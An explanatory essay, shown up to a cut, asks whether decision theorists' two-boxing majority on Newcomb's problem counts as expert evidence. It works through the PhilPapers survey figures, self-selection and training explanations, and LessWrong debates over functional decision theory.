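# Does the two-boxing majority among decision theorists count as expert evidence on Newcomb's problem?

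## Newcomb's problem and what surveys of philosophers found

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy concerned with how a rational person should choose. Someone faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent track record has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The chooser knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes are fixed before the choice is made.

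The physicist William Newcomb came up with the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and Martin Gardner then wrote about it in *Scientific American*, where it drew more mail than any other subject of his column. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken just the opaque box: "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and wrote that they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with each half thinking the other silly (quoted in the review *Newcomb's Problem*).

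Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and most specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes. To judge whether that majority is evidence for two-boxing, an outsider first needs to know how many people it consists of, what question they answered, and how far their views differ from everyone else's.

### The two arguments

There are four possible outcomes.

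| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the dominance argument, two-boxing is better whatever the predictor did, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether or not the million is there. The chooser can't affect whether it is there, because the predictor has already made the prediction.

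The argument for one-boxing starts from what the choice reveals. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Then someone who one-boxes should be 99% confident of finding the million, and someone who two-boxes should be 99% confident of finding the opaque box empty. Weighting the outcomes by those probabilities gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
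- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't have to be anywhere near that good. With these payoffs one-boxing comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Each argument rests on a general theory. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), people should choose the act that, taken as evidence about the world, gives the best expected outcome, which here is one-boxing. According to causal decision theory (CDT), they should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. If the chooser thinks the probability is *p* that the million is already in the box, CDT uses the same *p* for both acts, so two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* is. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental study of how lay people handle the problem, describes the disagreement as being about whether all evidential links between act and world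 should count, as in EDT, or only causal ones, as in CDT.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer. James Joyce, one of the theory's main proponents, distinguishes how good it would be to learn that you had done an act from how much good the act does. Learning that you had one-boxed would be very good news, since you would almost certainly be a millionaire, but Joyce holds that this gives you no reason to give up the $1,000.

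A respondent's choice of one box or two also doesn't reliably show whether they accept EDT or CDT. Several other theories recommend one-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn has argued that causal decision theorists should one-box too. Dilip Ninan points out that CDT itself may recommend one-boxing to a person who gives even a small credence to the idea that the choice somehow influences the contents of the box. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more if the choice has this influence and $1,000 less if it doesn't, so a credence above one in a thousand is enough for a respondent who fully accepts CDT to choose one box.

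### Whom the surveys asked

David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed philosophers twice through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In November 2009 they polled faculty at 99 departments in North America, Britain, Australasia and continental Europe, which they chose mainly from a ranking of graduate programmes. They invited 1,972 people, and 931 (about 47%) replied. Other people, including students, also answered, and the survey's website reports those groups separately.

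The second survey ran in October and November 2020 and covered a much broader group. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes it in detail. In six English-speaking countries, the survey covered all regular faculty in departments that grant a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. Elsewhere, it covered philosophers in comparable departments who publish in English. Of these 7,685 people, 1,785 (23%) finished the survey. There seems to have been no survey of the profession on that scale since.

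The question in both surveys was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It didn't describe the set-up, whereas some other questions, such as the trolley question, did. Respondents could accept or lean toward an answer, or choose one of several options for doing neither.

In the 2020 survey, respondents picked their own areas of specialization from a fixed list. They could pick more than one, and 48 people picked decision theory. Bourget and Chalmers call self-reported specialization a "useful if imperfect proxy" for research on a given question. It gives an epistemologist with a side interest in rational choice the same weight as someone who has spent a career on causal decision theory.

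In the 2009 survey, the large "other" category on this question included everyone who did not accept or lean toward one of the two answers. Of the 217 undergraduates who responded, 142 fell into this category. Most of them, 114, said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue, while 13 skipped the question and 9 were undecided. Two thought there was no fact of the matter, two held an intermediate view and two rejected both answers.

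### What they answered

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* lists 198 one-boxers and 292 two-boxers among 931 faculty. A LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, reproduces the undergraduate and specialist counts from the same survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two.

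| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxing among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 40 (18%) | 35 (16%) | 47% |
| Faculty, 2009 | 931 | 198 (21%) | 292 (31%) | 60% |
| Specialists, 2009 | 31 | 8 (26%) | 19 (61%) | 70% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 334 (31%) | 418 (39%) | 56% |
| Specialists, 2020 | 48 | 10 (21%) | 35 (73%) | 78% |

The bottom row needs some reconstruction. The shares quoted for the 48 specialists in the 2020 survey are 21% for one-boxing and 73% for two-boxing, which comes to 10 and 35 people. Bourget and Chalmers instead report shares among respondents who gave one of the two answers, and on that measure 22.7% of specialists one-boxed, against 46.1% of non-specialists. The specialist figures agree if one specialist endorsed both answers, which the 2020 form allowed, because that leaves 44 people, and 10 out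 of 44 is 22.7%.

As far as anyone can tell, philosophers did not drift toward one-boxing between the surveys, even though two-boxing falls from 60% to 56% in the last column. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the headline figures. The 2020 survey covered a far broader population, and its form made it easier to endorse more than one answer. Its percentages also leave out the 714 people who skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem, while the 2009 percentages include such people. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments and treated "other" the same way in both surveys, one-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Answers also changed little among people who took both surveys.

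Unfamiliarity also distorts the comparison between specialists and faculty in general in the 2009 survey. In the raw figures, 61% of specialists favored two-boxing, against 31% of faculty, a gap of 30 percentage points. But 47% of the faculty were counted under "other", against 13% of the specialists. Among people who picked a side, the gap shrinks to about 11 points. So nearly two thirds of the raw gap comes from how many people picked a side at all, and much of that must be due to who knew the puzzle. The 2020 data support this, since more than two thirds of the philosophers who endorsed neither one-boxing nor two-boxing had skipped the question or said they were unfamiliar with it. However, setting "other" aside also excludes people who know the problem well and can't decide, and a large undecided group would itself be informative about the state of the argument.

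After the correction, the share who two-box still rises with expertise, from 47% of undergraduates with a view to 60% of faculty and 70% of specialists. Both critics and defenders of the specialist majority have to explain this pattern. However, the undergraduate and specialist figures come from small samples of 75 students, who were unusual among undergraduates in knowing the problem at all, and 27 specialists.

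### How firm the specialist figures are

With samples this small, chance alone could move the percentages a long way. A rough 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well with small samples) runs from 44% to 76% for the 19 two-boxers out of 31 in 2009, and from 59% to 83% for the 35 out of 48 in 2020. If the undecided count against two-boxing, the 2009 survey is compatible with an even split among specialists, but the 2020 survey is not.

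The same calculation for the 27 specialists who took a side in 2009 gives a range of 52% to 84%. The faculty figure of 60% falls well within that range, so the 2009 survey alone can't establish that specialists with a view differ from other philosophers with a view. In the 2020 survey, the gap of 23 points between specialists and the rest is statistically significant, and Bourget and Chalmers list it among the largest specialist effects they found. The 2020 results therefore give better support to an argument from the specialist majority.

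These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the specialists who replied are a random sample of decision theorists, but more than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not finish the survey. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers of philosophers as a whole to match the profession's mix of fields and genders. One-boxing fell from 18.7% to 17.4% and two-boxing from 23.4% to 21.2% (counting everyone, including those unfamiliar with the problem), so the ratio stayed about the same. That is mildly reassuring, but the reweighting does not address the possibility that decision theorists with firm views on Newcomb's problem were more likely to reply than their colleagues. The two surveys also do not independently confirm each other, since some specialists may well have answered both.

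The intervals also assume that the specialists reached their views independently, and this assumption matters more for the question of evidence. Decision theorists read the same papers and often learned the problem from one another, so agreement among 35 of them could provide much less information than agreement among 35 people who had worked it out alone.

### People outside philosophy

Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered the polls they could find on Newcomb's problem. In most polls conducted outside professional philosophy, more respondents chose one box than two, and the largest samples came closest to an even split. Some of these polls surveyed LessWrong readers, who favor one-boxing by a wide margin, so the collection does not represent the general public.

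*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews older results for non-philosophers, and in each of them a majority took one box. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their choice after a column that set out both arguments, and 483 of them (74%) took one box. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants did so, though it is unclear whether these people understood that their choice could not affect the prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent that misunderstanding in 1992 by making the predictor a computer program that used a database of earlier choices, and 65% of their 40 participants still took one box. They attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the prediction without actually believing that they can.

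The study's own two experiments produced opposite majorities. Both replaced the boxes with a game show in which the host offers the contestant $1,000, and a machine has already transferred $1 million to the contestant's bank account if it predicted a refusal. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (85%) refused the money. In the second, 61 of 92 (66%) took it.

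The second version differed from the first in three ways. It added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the contestant arrives on the show, to rule out any backward influence from choice to prediction. It asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and the new ones made participants work out what happens when the machine is wrong. It also recruited through a different website. The researchers suspect that the questions explain most of the difference in results, because Shafir and Tversky had included similar wording about the predictor and still found a one-boxing majority. On their account, people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and having to think through a mistaken prediction stops them from doing so.

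That explanation is plausible, but the design can't confirm it, because all three changes came at once. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of its participants for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the results describe people who can pass a short test about the rules, and the second test was harder than the first. Spelling out the predictor's possible errors, after telling people that it has made two million predictions without one, might also nudge them toward the dominance argument as much as it clarifies the problem.

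Even so, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about the claim that ordinary people naturally one-box until they study philosophy. If the second experiment is the better test, lay people who understand the problem take both boxes at about the same rate as philosophy faculty who have a view on it, and the two-boxing majority among specialists looks much less unusual.

These participants may not have arrived at the specialists' reasons. The experimenters also asked them to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather discover they had made. Someone who follows Joyce should hope to learn that they refused the $1,000, since that would mean the million is almost certainly in the bank. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

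## Self-selection: who becomes a decision theorist

Specialists may two-box more often than other philosophers simply because people who already leaned toward two-boxing were more likely to become specialists. Critics of the majority argue as follows:

- People who lean toward two-boxing enter decision theory, or stay in it, more often than people who lean toward one-boxing.
- They would do this just as much if two-boxing were wrong.
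- So the two-boxing majority is weak evidence about which choice is right.

The self-selection argument doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly. Every two-boxer in the field could have excellent reasons, and the headcount would still mislead an outsider if one-boxers with equally good reasons had chosen to work on something else.

Selection could happen at several points in a career, and not all of it is self-selection. Students decide whether to write a thesis on decision theory, hiring committees decide who gets a job, and some people later move into other fields. A student's choice of topic is largely a matter of taste, which may have little to do with whether two-boxing is right. Hiring committees, however, are supposed to pick people who argue well. If they succeed, and if people who argue well are more often right, then a majority produced by hiring is evidence for two-boxing. But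 committees of two-boxers might simply prefer candidates who agree with them, in which case the majority would not be evidence.

### How much selection it would take

Suppose 1,000 students split evenly on Newcomb's problem, and 6% of the two-boxers but only 2% of the one-boxers become decision theorists. The field then has 30 two-boxers and 10 one-boxers, a 75% majority for two-boxing, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Only the ratio of the entry rates matters, so rates of 3% and 1% would give the same split.

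In the 2020 survey, specialists favored two-boxing over one-boxing by 35 to 10. The strength of self-selection needed to produce that split by itself depends on the population the specialists came from.

| Starting population | Two-boxers per one-boxer | How many times as often two-boxers must enter |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Undergraduates with a view, 2009 | 0.88 | 4.0 |
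| Lay participants, first game-show experiment | 0.18 | 19.6 |
| Lay participants, second game-show experiment | 1.97 | 1.8 |

Nobody knows which of these populations best resembles future decision theorists before they enter the field. The figure of 2.8 is also uncertain. Excluding the specialists from the "all philosophers" group raises it to about 3.0. With only 45 specialists in the comparison, a rough 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.

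A factor of 2.8 can build up from small differences without anyone involved noticing a bias. If two-boxers were about 1.4 times as likely as one-boxers to choose the field, 1.4 times as likely to get a job in it and 1.4 times as likely to stay, the combined factor would be about 2.8.

Another problem with using philosophers in general as the baseline is that they are a selected group too. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that faculty had been "subject to further selection" since their undergraduate days. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on what the survey results imply about God, draws the general lesson that anyone who uses selection to explain away the specialists' views can't then treat the views of philosophers at large as an unbiased measure of the arguments' strength.

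The same goes for the critics' own community. In LessWrong's 2012 reader survey, 726 people one-boxed and 78 two-boxed. If selection alone produced that result from the split among philosophers, one-boxers would have to be nearly twelve times as likely as two-boxers to join the forum and answer its survey. One commenter on the post, though, described LessWrong as self-selecting and recalled finding one-boxing obvious before reading about it there.

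### When selection removes the evidence

Whether a majority is evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the majority if two-boxing is right divided by its probability if two-boxing is wrong. For example, an outsider might start out 50% confident that two-boxing is right. She thinks a majority this large had a 60% chance of arising if two-boxing is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The ratio is 3, so learning about the majority should raise her confidence to 75%.

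Now she learns that the field attracts two-boxers so strongly that the majority had a 60% chance of arising whether or not two-boxing is right. The ratio falls to 1, and she should go back to 50%. With weaker selection, the majority might have had a 60% chance of arising if two-boxing is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The ratio would then be 1.5, and she should end up at 60%.

To dismiss the two-boxing majority as a product of self-selection, critics must show both that two-boxers are more likely than one-boxers to become decision theorists and that two-boxers would enter the field just as often if two-boxing were wrong. The second claim fails if, for instance, students work through the arguments in an introductory course, the better arguments tend to persuade them, and those who feel they have understood the problem go on to specialize. The majority view among specialists would then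 be some evidence of which arguments are better.

Selection also has to be strong enough to explain the size of the majority. If selection alone would have made 60% of the field two-boxers, and the actual figure is 78%, then something else produced the difference, possibly good arguments. And if the field attracts one-boxers, perhaps because they want to overturn the reigning theory, the majority is better evidence than it looks, because it formed despite selection in the other direction.

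Even if it fully succeeds, this objection is only undercutting, meaning that it removes the support the majority gave to two-boxing without supporting one-boxing. The outsider in the example returns to 50% and has no reason to go lower. For the specialists' views to support one-boxing, the likelihood ratio would have to be below 1, so that a two-boxing majority would be *more* probable if one-boxing were right than if two-boxing were. That would require something like the field repelling people because they see the correct answer, which is a much stranger claim than that people gravitate to topics they like.

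### The 2012 exchange on LessWrong

A version of the objection came up in the comments on *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (Muehlhauser 2012), a LessWrong post listing academic work that overlaps with the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. A commenter, Thrasymachus, complained that the forum treated open philosophical questions, such as free will, as settled, and linked to a poll of philosophers. Another commenter noticed that the polled philosophers also seemed to prefer two-boxing, and asked why their opinion should carry much weight.

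That question assumes one-boxing is correct and counts two-boxing against the experts, so it isn't yet about selection. The assumption may be reasonable for someone with very strong independent grounds, but it can't help an outsider trying to find out which answer is right. Thrasymachus replied that most specialists in decision theory two-box. The other commenter proposed actually running the experiment, predicting that the one-boxers would win and the two-boxers would regret their choice. Thrasymachus answered that this was a standard argument, discussed at length in the literature, and that it must be less decisive than it looks if most people who study the issue aren't persuaded by it.

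The opponent conceded that this called for a slight update, but suspected that the people polled had made a career out of the debate and so "perhaps wouldn't like the discussion to be definitively over". The opponent added that theologians and priests are perhaps not the best people to ask whether God exists.

Thrasymachus replied that decision theorists have plenty of other things to discuss, so they don't need an artificial controversy about Newcomb's problem to keep their jobs. Thrasymachus also argued that, unlike people who discuss religion, they are unlikely to have had convictions about their subject before they studied it, but accepted that philosophers of religion, the relevant experts on God, are subject to a similar selection effect.

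The remark about careers is the weaker half of the objection because people who want a debate to continue have no particular reason to take one side of it. If anything, that motive would lead us to expect an evenly divided field, but specialists in 2009 already favored two-boxing by more than two to one.

The comparison with theologians is a real selection argument, and Thrasymachus's answer to it is only partly convincing. Few people do arrive at university with a view on Newcomb's problem, and more than half the undergraduates in the 2009 survey said they didn't know it well enough to answer. But selection can work without a prior view, by acting on the intuition a student has on first meeting the problem or on a general temperament that happens to go with two-boxing. It can also act later, on graduate students who have formed a view and are deciding whether to stay.

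Later in the thread, the opponent proposed using as experts the majority of informed people with an IQ above 130 who also one-box. This shows the selection problem clearly, because a panel's agreement on an answer isn't evidence for it if the members were chosen for giving that answer.

### Philosophers of religion as a test case

Philosophy of religion is a useful comparison because researchers have asked philosophers in that field what they believed earlier in life. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, analyzed questionnaires from 139 philosophers of religion, whom she recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. They explained in their own words why they had chosen the field and whether their religious beliefs had changed, and two coders sorted the answers.

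About 61% of respondents were theists. As reasons for specializing, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and 33.1% philosophical interest (they could give several reasons). Only 7.2% said they wanted to spread or defend a religious view. De Cruz warns that respondents may have understated such motives because philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

The reported changes of belief are better evidence. Seventeen respondents had lost their religious belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had moved from atheism or agnosticism to belief. Without these changes, the share of believers would be about three percentage points higher. Only 11 of the 85 theists had ever been atheists or agnostics. So study doesn't seem to have created the theist majority, and most of it must come from who entered the field and who stayed. The sample can't separate these two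 effects because people who lost their faith and then left had no chance to answer.

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports that in the 2009 survey, 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 11.6% of other philosophers. If selection explains the whole difference, theists were about 20 times as likely as non-theists to specialize in religion. Two later surveys that De Cruz lists give factors of about 9. Selection in one field of philosophy can therefore be several times stronger than the factor of 2.8 that the critics need in decision theory. The fact that a view becomes more common with specialization is also not in itself a sign that specialists have learned something.

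Decision theory may not work the same way. Religion gives people an obvious personal stake in the subject before they study it, and it is hard to name a comparable stake in Newcomb's problem. De Cruz expects irrelevant influences to matter most where philosophy overlaps with opinions that lay people commonly hold, as in ethics, politics and religion, and decision theory has little such overlap. Draper and Nichols, whose 2013 critique she discusses, hold that cognitive bias and group influence affect philosophy of religion more than other parts of philosophy, so their criticism doesn't automatically apply to decision theory either. Hiring may also differ, since 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, some of which may prefer believers, whereas no university has an official position on Newcomb's problem.

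The religion studies show that strong selection is possible among philosophers. They leave it quite uncertain whether decision theory has any.

### Theism and one-boxing

Selection could still favor two-boxers indirectly, through a trait correlated with two-boxing, such as atheism. In the 2009 data, most theists with an opinion one-boxed while atheists leaned toward two-boxing, with a correlation of 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers (p = 0.001). Specialists in decision theory were also more atheistic than faculty in general, according to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* If atheists find decision theory more appealing for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, the field will attract extra two-boxers even if none of them had heard of the problem when they entered. Thrasymachus's point about prior convictions therefore doesn't rule out this kind of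 selection.

Atheism does correlate with two-boxing, but much too weakly to explain the specialist majority. If about a fifth of philosophers with a view on God are theists, a correlation of 0.125 means that atheists two-box roughly 15 percentage points more often than theists. A field with no theists would then two-box only about 3 points more often than philosophers in general. The actual gap between specialists and philosophers in general was about 11 points in 2009 and 22 in 2020.

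Other traits could add to this. The specialists were also more inclined to physicalism (the view that the mind is wholly physical) and to compatibilism (the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world), and two-boxers in general were more likely to be physicalists. But such views tend to occur together, so their effects can't just be added up. A commenter on the same post proposed a different trait, seeing oneself as rational. On this account, one-boxing feels like magical thinking, and two-boxers can tell themselves that they lost only because the game penalizes rationality. A field devoted to rational choice could well attract people who see themselves that way, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

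The correlation can also support two-boxing. Someone who thinks atheism and physicalism are correct could take it to mean that people who get other philosophical questions right tend to two-box, though a theist could take it as evidence for one-boxing. The one-boxer who wrote the post treated the pattern as one more reason to re-examine that choice.

### What decision theorists thought before they entered

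Settling the matter would require a record of what decision theorists thought about Newcomb's problem before they joined the field, and of what fellow students who didn't join thought. No such record seems to exist. De Cruz's questionnaire has no counterpart for decision theorists, and the undergraduates surveyed in 2009 answered only once, with no follow-up to find out which of them specialized.

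The closest evidence comes from nine graduate students in the 2009 survey who listed decision theory as a specialization. Three accepted two-boxing, two accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, and four gave other answers. Three out of five is compatible with a true two-boxing share of about 23% to 88%, so it can't show whether the majority already existed at that stage. Of the 43 graduate students in philosophy of religion, 33 (77%) were theists, about the same share as among faculty in the field.

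A direct test would be simple to design. Lecturers could ask students about Newcomb's problem at the start of a first course in decision theory, before assigning any of the literature, and again at the end, then check years later who went on to write a thesis on the subject. If the entry ratio is near 2.8, future specialists' initial answers would already differ from those of the other students. Because so few students become decision theorists, the study would need to pool data from many universities over many years.

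## Training: learning from arguments or absorbing the field's view

Training can change the views of people in a field, whereas selection changes who is in it. Someone who one-boxed as a student may two-box ten years later because of what they read or whom they work with. If good arguments changed their mind, the specialist majority is evidence for two-boxing. If students adopt their teachers' view without weighing the arguments, the majority is little better as evidence than the opinion of whoever held the view first.

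The surveys don't show whether specialists learn two-boxing from arguments or absorb it from their field. In 2009, 47% of undergraduates with a view two-boxed, against 70% of specialists. If people chose their field for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, and nobody switched from two-boxing to one-boxing, then about 43% of the future specialists who started as one-boxers must have switched. They could have switched after working through the case for causal decision theory, or to fit in with a supervisor. Or perhaps nobody switched, and the whole difference arose because two-boxers were more likely to enter the field. A survey that questions different people at different career stages can't distinguish between these explanations.

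Bourget and Chalmers accept that their data don't show whether specializing shapes people's views or people's views shape what they specialize in. They see some case for giving specialists' views extra weight if specializing shaped those views. But that condition isn't strict enough, because specializing can also shape views through conformity. A student who defers to her field may be acting sensibly, but her view adds no evidence beyond the views she deferred to.

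### People who answered twice

About 340 philosophers, judging by how the percentages round, answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020. In this group, one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%. Each side lost about five people to "other", so the balance between them stayed the same. On the trolley problem, the same people moved 5.9 points toward not switching, so the comparison can detect a change.

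If training moves people toward two-boxing, it probably does so mostly before they join a faculty. If pressure to conform had kept acting on established philosophers, the one-boxing minority should have shrunk over the eleven years, and it didn't. However, most of these philosophers were not decision theorists and may never have felt any pressure on the subject. Equal numbers could also have switched in each direction, which would have left the totals unchanged.

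### Shulman's reading and Yudkowsky's reply

Carl Shulman, who wrote *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* in 2013, would one-box himself, but he took the trend toward two-boxing from undergraduates to specialists as a reason to re-examine his view. He also applied the training explanation to his own side. LessWrong readers had less philosophical training than professionals, and nearly all the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. He thought opinion there might shift if academics came to the forum to argue for two-boxing, or if the social pressure to one-box eased. A majority of the readers he polled put their confidence at 99% or higher, even though they had mostly heard one side.

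One commenter compared LessWrong to a university department built around the leading proponent of some theory, where more people accept the theory than elsewhere. They may have heard unusually strong arguments for it, its opponents may have gone to other universities, or they may be following their leader. The commenter argued that whatever mix of these explains the department's views should also explain the prevailing view on LessWrong. The same reasoning seems to apply to decision theory, where defenders of CDT wrote much of the literature.

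Shulman also guessed that new graduate students would move toward one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code before playing a game. He doubted that this would move them all the way from almost 3:1 for two-boxing to LessWrong's 9:1 for one-boxing. But if he is right, the size of the two-boxing majority depends partly on what graduate students read.

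Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that, on the most charitable interpretation, the specialists had the bad luck to accept "an edifice of persuasive, technical, but ultimately incorrect argument". A convincing technical theory happened to recommend two-boxing, he said, while explaining why one should one-box took an even more technical theory, which nobody had built.

On this account the specialists did respond to arguments, but only one side had a fully developed case. Yudkowsky assumes that one-boxing is correct, so his explanation can't be a reason to believe it. But an outsider can use the explanation without that assumption. If specialists would have followed whichever theory someone worked out first, their majority mainly reflects which theory came first.

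The weak point is that specialists already had a developed theory that recommends one-boxing, evidential decision theory (EDT), so two-boxing wasn't the only choice with a theory behind it. Yudkowsky answers that EDT goes wrong elsewhere, for instance in medical cases where a hidden condition causes both a harmless habit and a disease. EDT seems to recommend giving up the habit, even though doing so would not prevent the disease. But able defenders of EDT, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, argue that it recommends this only in very unusual versions of the case.

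### Did a better theory convert the field?

Along with his explanation, Yudkowsky predicted that better accounts of his own approach, timeless decision theory, were on the way. He thought the field might go through "a large conversion" once it saw a good enough one, which would show that two-boxers had no other significant motive. He had already written a long paper on the theory. In 2017 he and Nate Soares posted a paper on its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to ask what would happen if its decision procedure recommended a given act. FDT recommends one-boxing because the predictor has in effect already worked out what that procedure recommends.

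Surveys show no swing to one-boxing among decision theorists by late 2020. Rob Bensinger's *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, compares specialists in similar sets of departments and reports that 19 of 31 two-boxed in 2009 and about 16 of 22 in 2020. Bensinger, who thinks decision theorists are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem, concluded that the field seemed to have gotten worse. With groups this small, the rise in the share of two-boxers could easily be chance.

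The field may not have seen a good enough account of FDT. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper. His most serious complaint was that an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give, and the paper doesn't explain how to work out probabilities under such an impossible supposition. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million.

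Schwarz also complained that the paper overlooked similar earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and that its criticisms of CDT and EDT were largely unoriginal or mistaken. He denied that the journal rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and noted that leading philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions.

Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

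So the prediction did not come true, but the test was weak. One referee doesn't represent the field, and many specialists may never have read the paper. A related paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but only months before the survey. Since Yudkowsky set no date and no standard for "good enough", a supporter can always say that the right account has yet to be written. The 2020 figures do count against the idea that specialists would drop two-boxing as soon as someone offered a technical alternative. But we would expect the same figures if specialists were conforming, and also if two-boxing were correct.

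### Which philosophers two-box

If contact with the field's arguments or culture produces two-boxing, philosophers who work further from decision theory should two-box less. Bensinger checked this by comparing subfields in the 2020 data, leaving out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. A selection:

| Specialization | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
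| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Philosophy of religion | 15 | 33% | 40% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |

Two-boxing led in every subfield he looked at except aesthetics and Greek and Roman philosophy. Both exceptions rest on very few people, since the percentages work out to four against three in aesthetics and seven against five in Greek and Roman philosophy.

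Bensinger offered two explanations, both of which he called low-confidence guesses made after seeing the results. He suggested that aestheticians, historians of philosophy, philosophers of religion and applied ethicists have spent less time in the culture of analytic philosophy (the dominant style in English-speaking departments), so their answers stay closer to the general public's, which he took to be one-boxing. Specialists in fields such as cognitive science, mathematics and metaphysics have had plenty of exposure to that culture, but he suggested that they were smart enough to see through the arguments for two-boxing, at least to some extent.

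A commenter objected that the two explanations together can fit almost any result. If philosophers in a field close to decision theory two-box, exposure explains it, and if they one-box, good judgment does. Bensinger largely agreed that his account deserved less credit for fitting the data for this reason, though he thought its two parts could be tested separately. He had already noted that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality one-boxed less than he would have expected, but pointed out that in a group that small, one faculty email thread about Newcomb's problem could change the result.

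The exposure hypothesis is the more useful of the two, and the larger samples give it some support. Two-boxing led by 15 points in the mostly high-ranking departments comparable to those of 2009, and by 8 points across the whole survey. But people exposed to analytic philosophy encounter its arguments as well as its habits, so even with a clear pattern, we couldn't tell which changed their minds. The hypothesis also depends on the public favoring one-boxing, and the lay participants in the second game-show experiment did not favor it.

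### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Decision theorists are familiar with the most obvious argument for one-boxing, though critics sometimes write as if they had overlooked it. Over many rounds of the game, most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. If two-boxers are so rational, the argument goes, why aren't they rich? Decision theorists call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and they have a standard answer to it.

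Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, explains the answer by comparing what each person could have had. A one-boxer who won a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who won a thousand chose between $1,000 and nothing. The one-boxer had better options but took the worse of them. Their winnings therefore don't show who chose well, just as the wealth of first-class passengers is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

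Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is better given what is already in the boxes, but thinks this is irrelevant because people who take it into account predictably end up with less. Schwarz responds with a bet, from a 2008 paper by Frank Arntzenius, in which EDT does predictably worse. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

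If you hear that you will win, $2 is better than $1, and if you hear that you will lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. So EDT always bets on the Red Sox, while CDT bets on the Yankees. The long-run averages per bet are:

- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70
- Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

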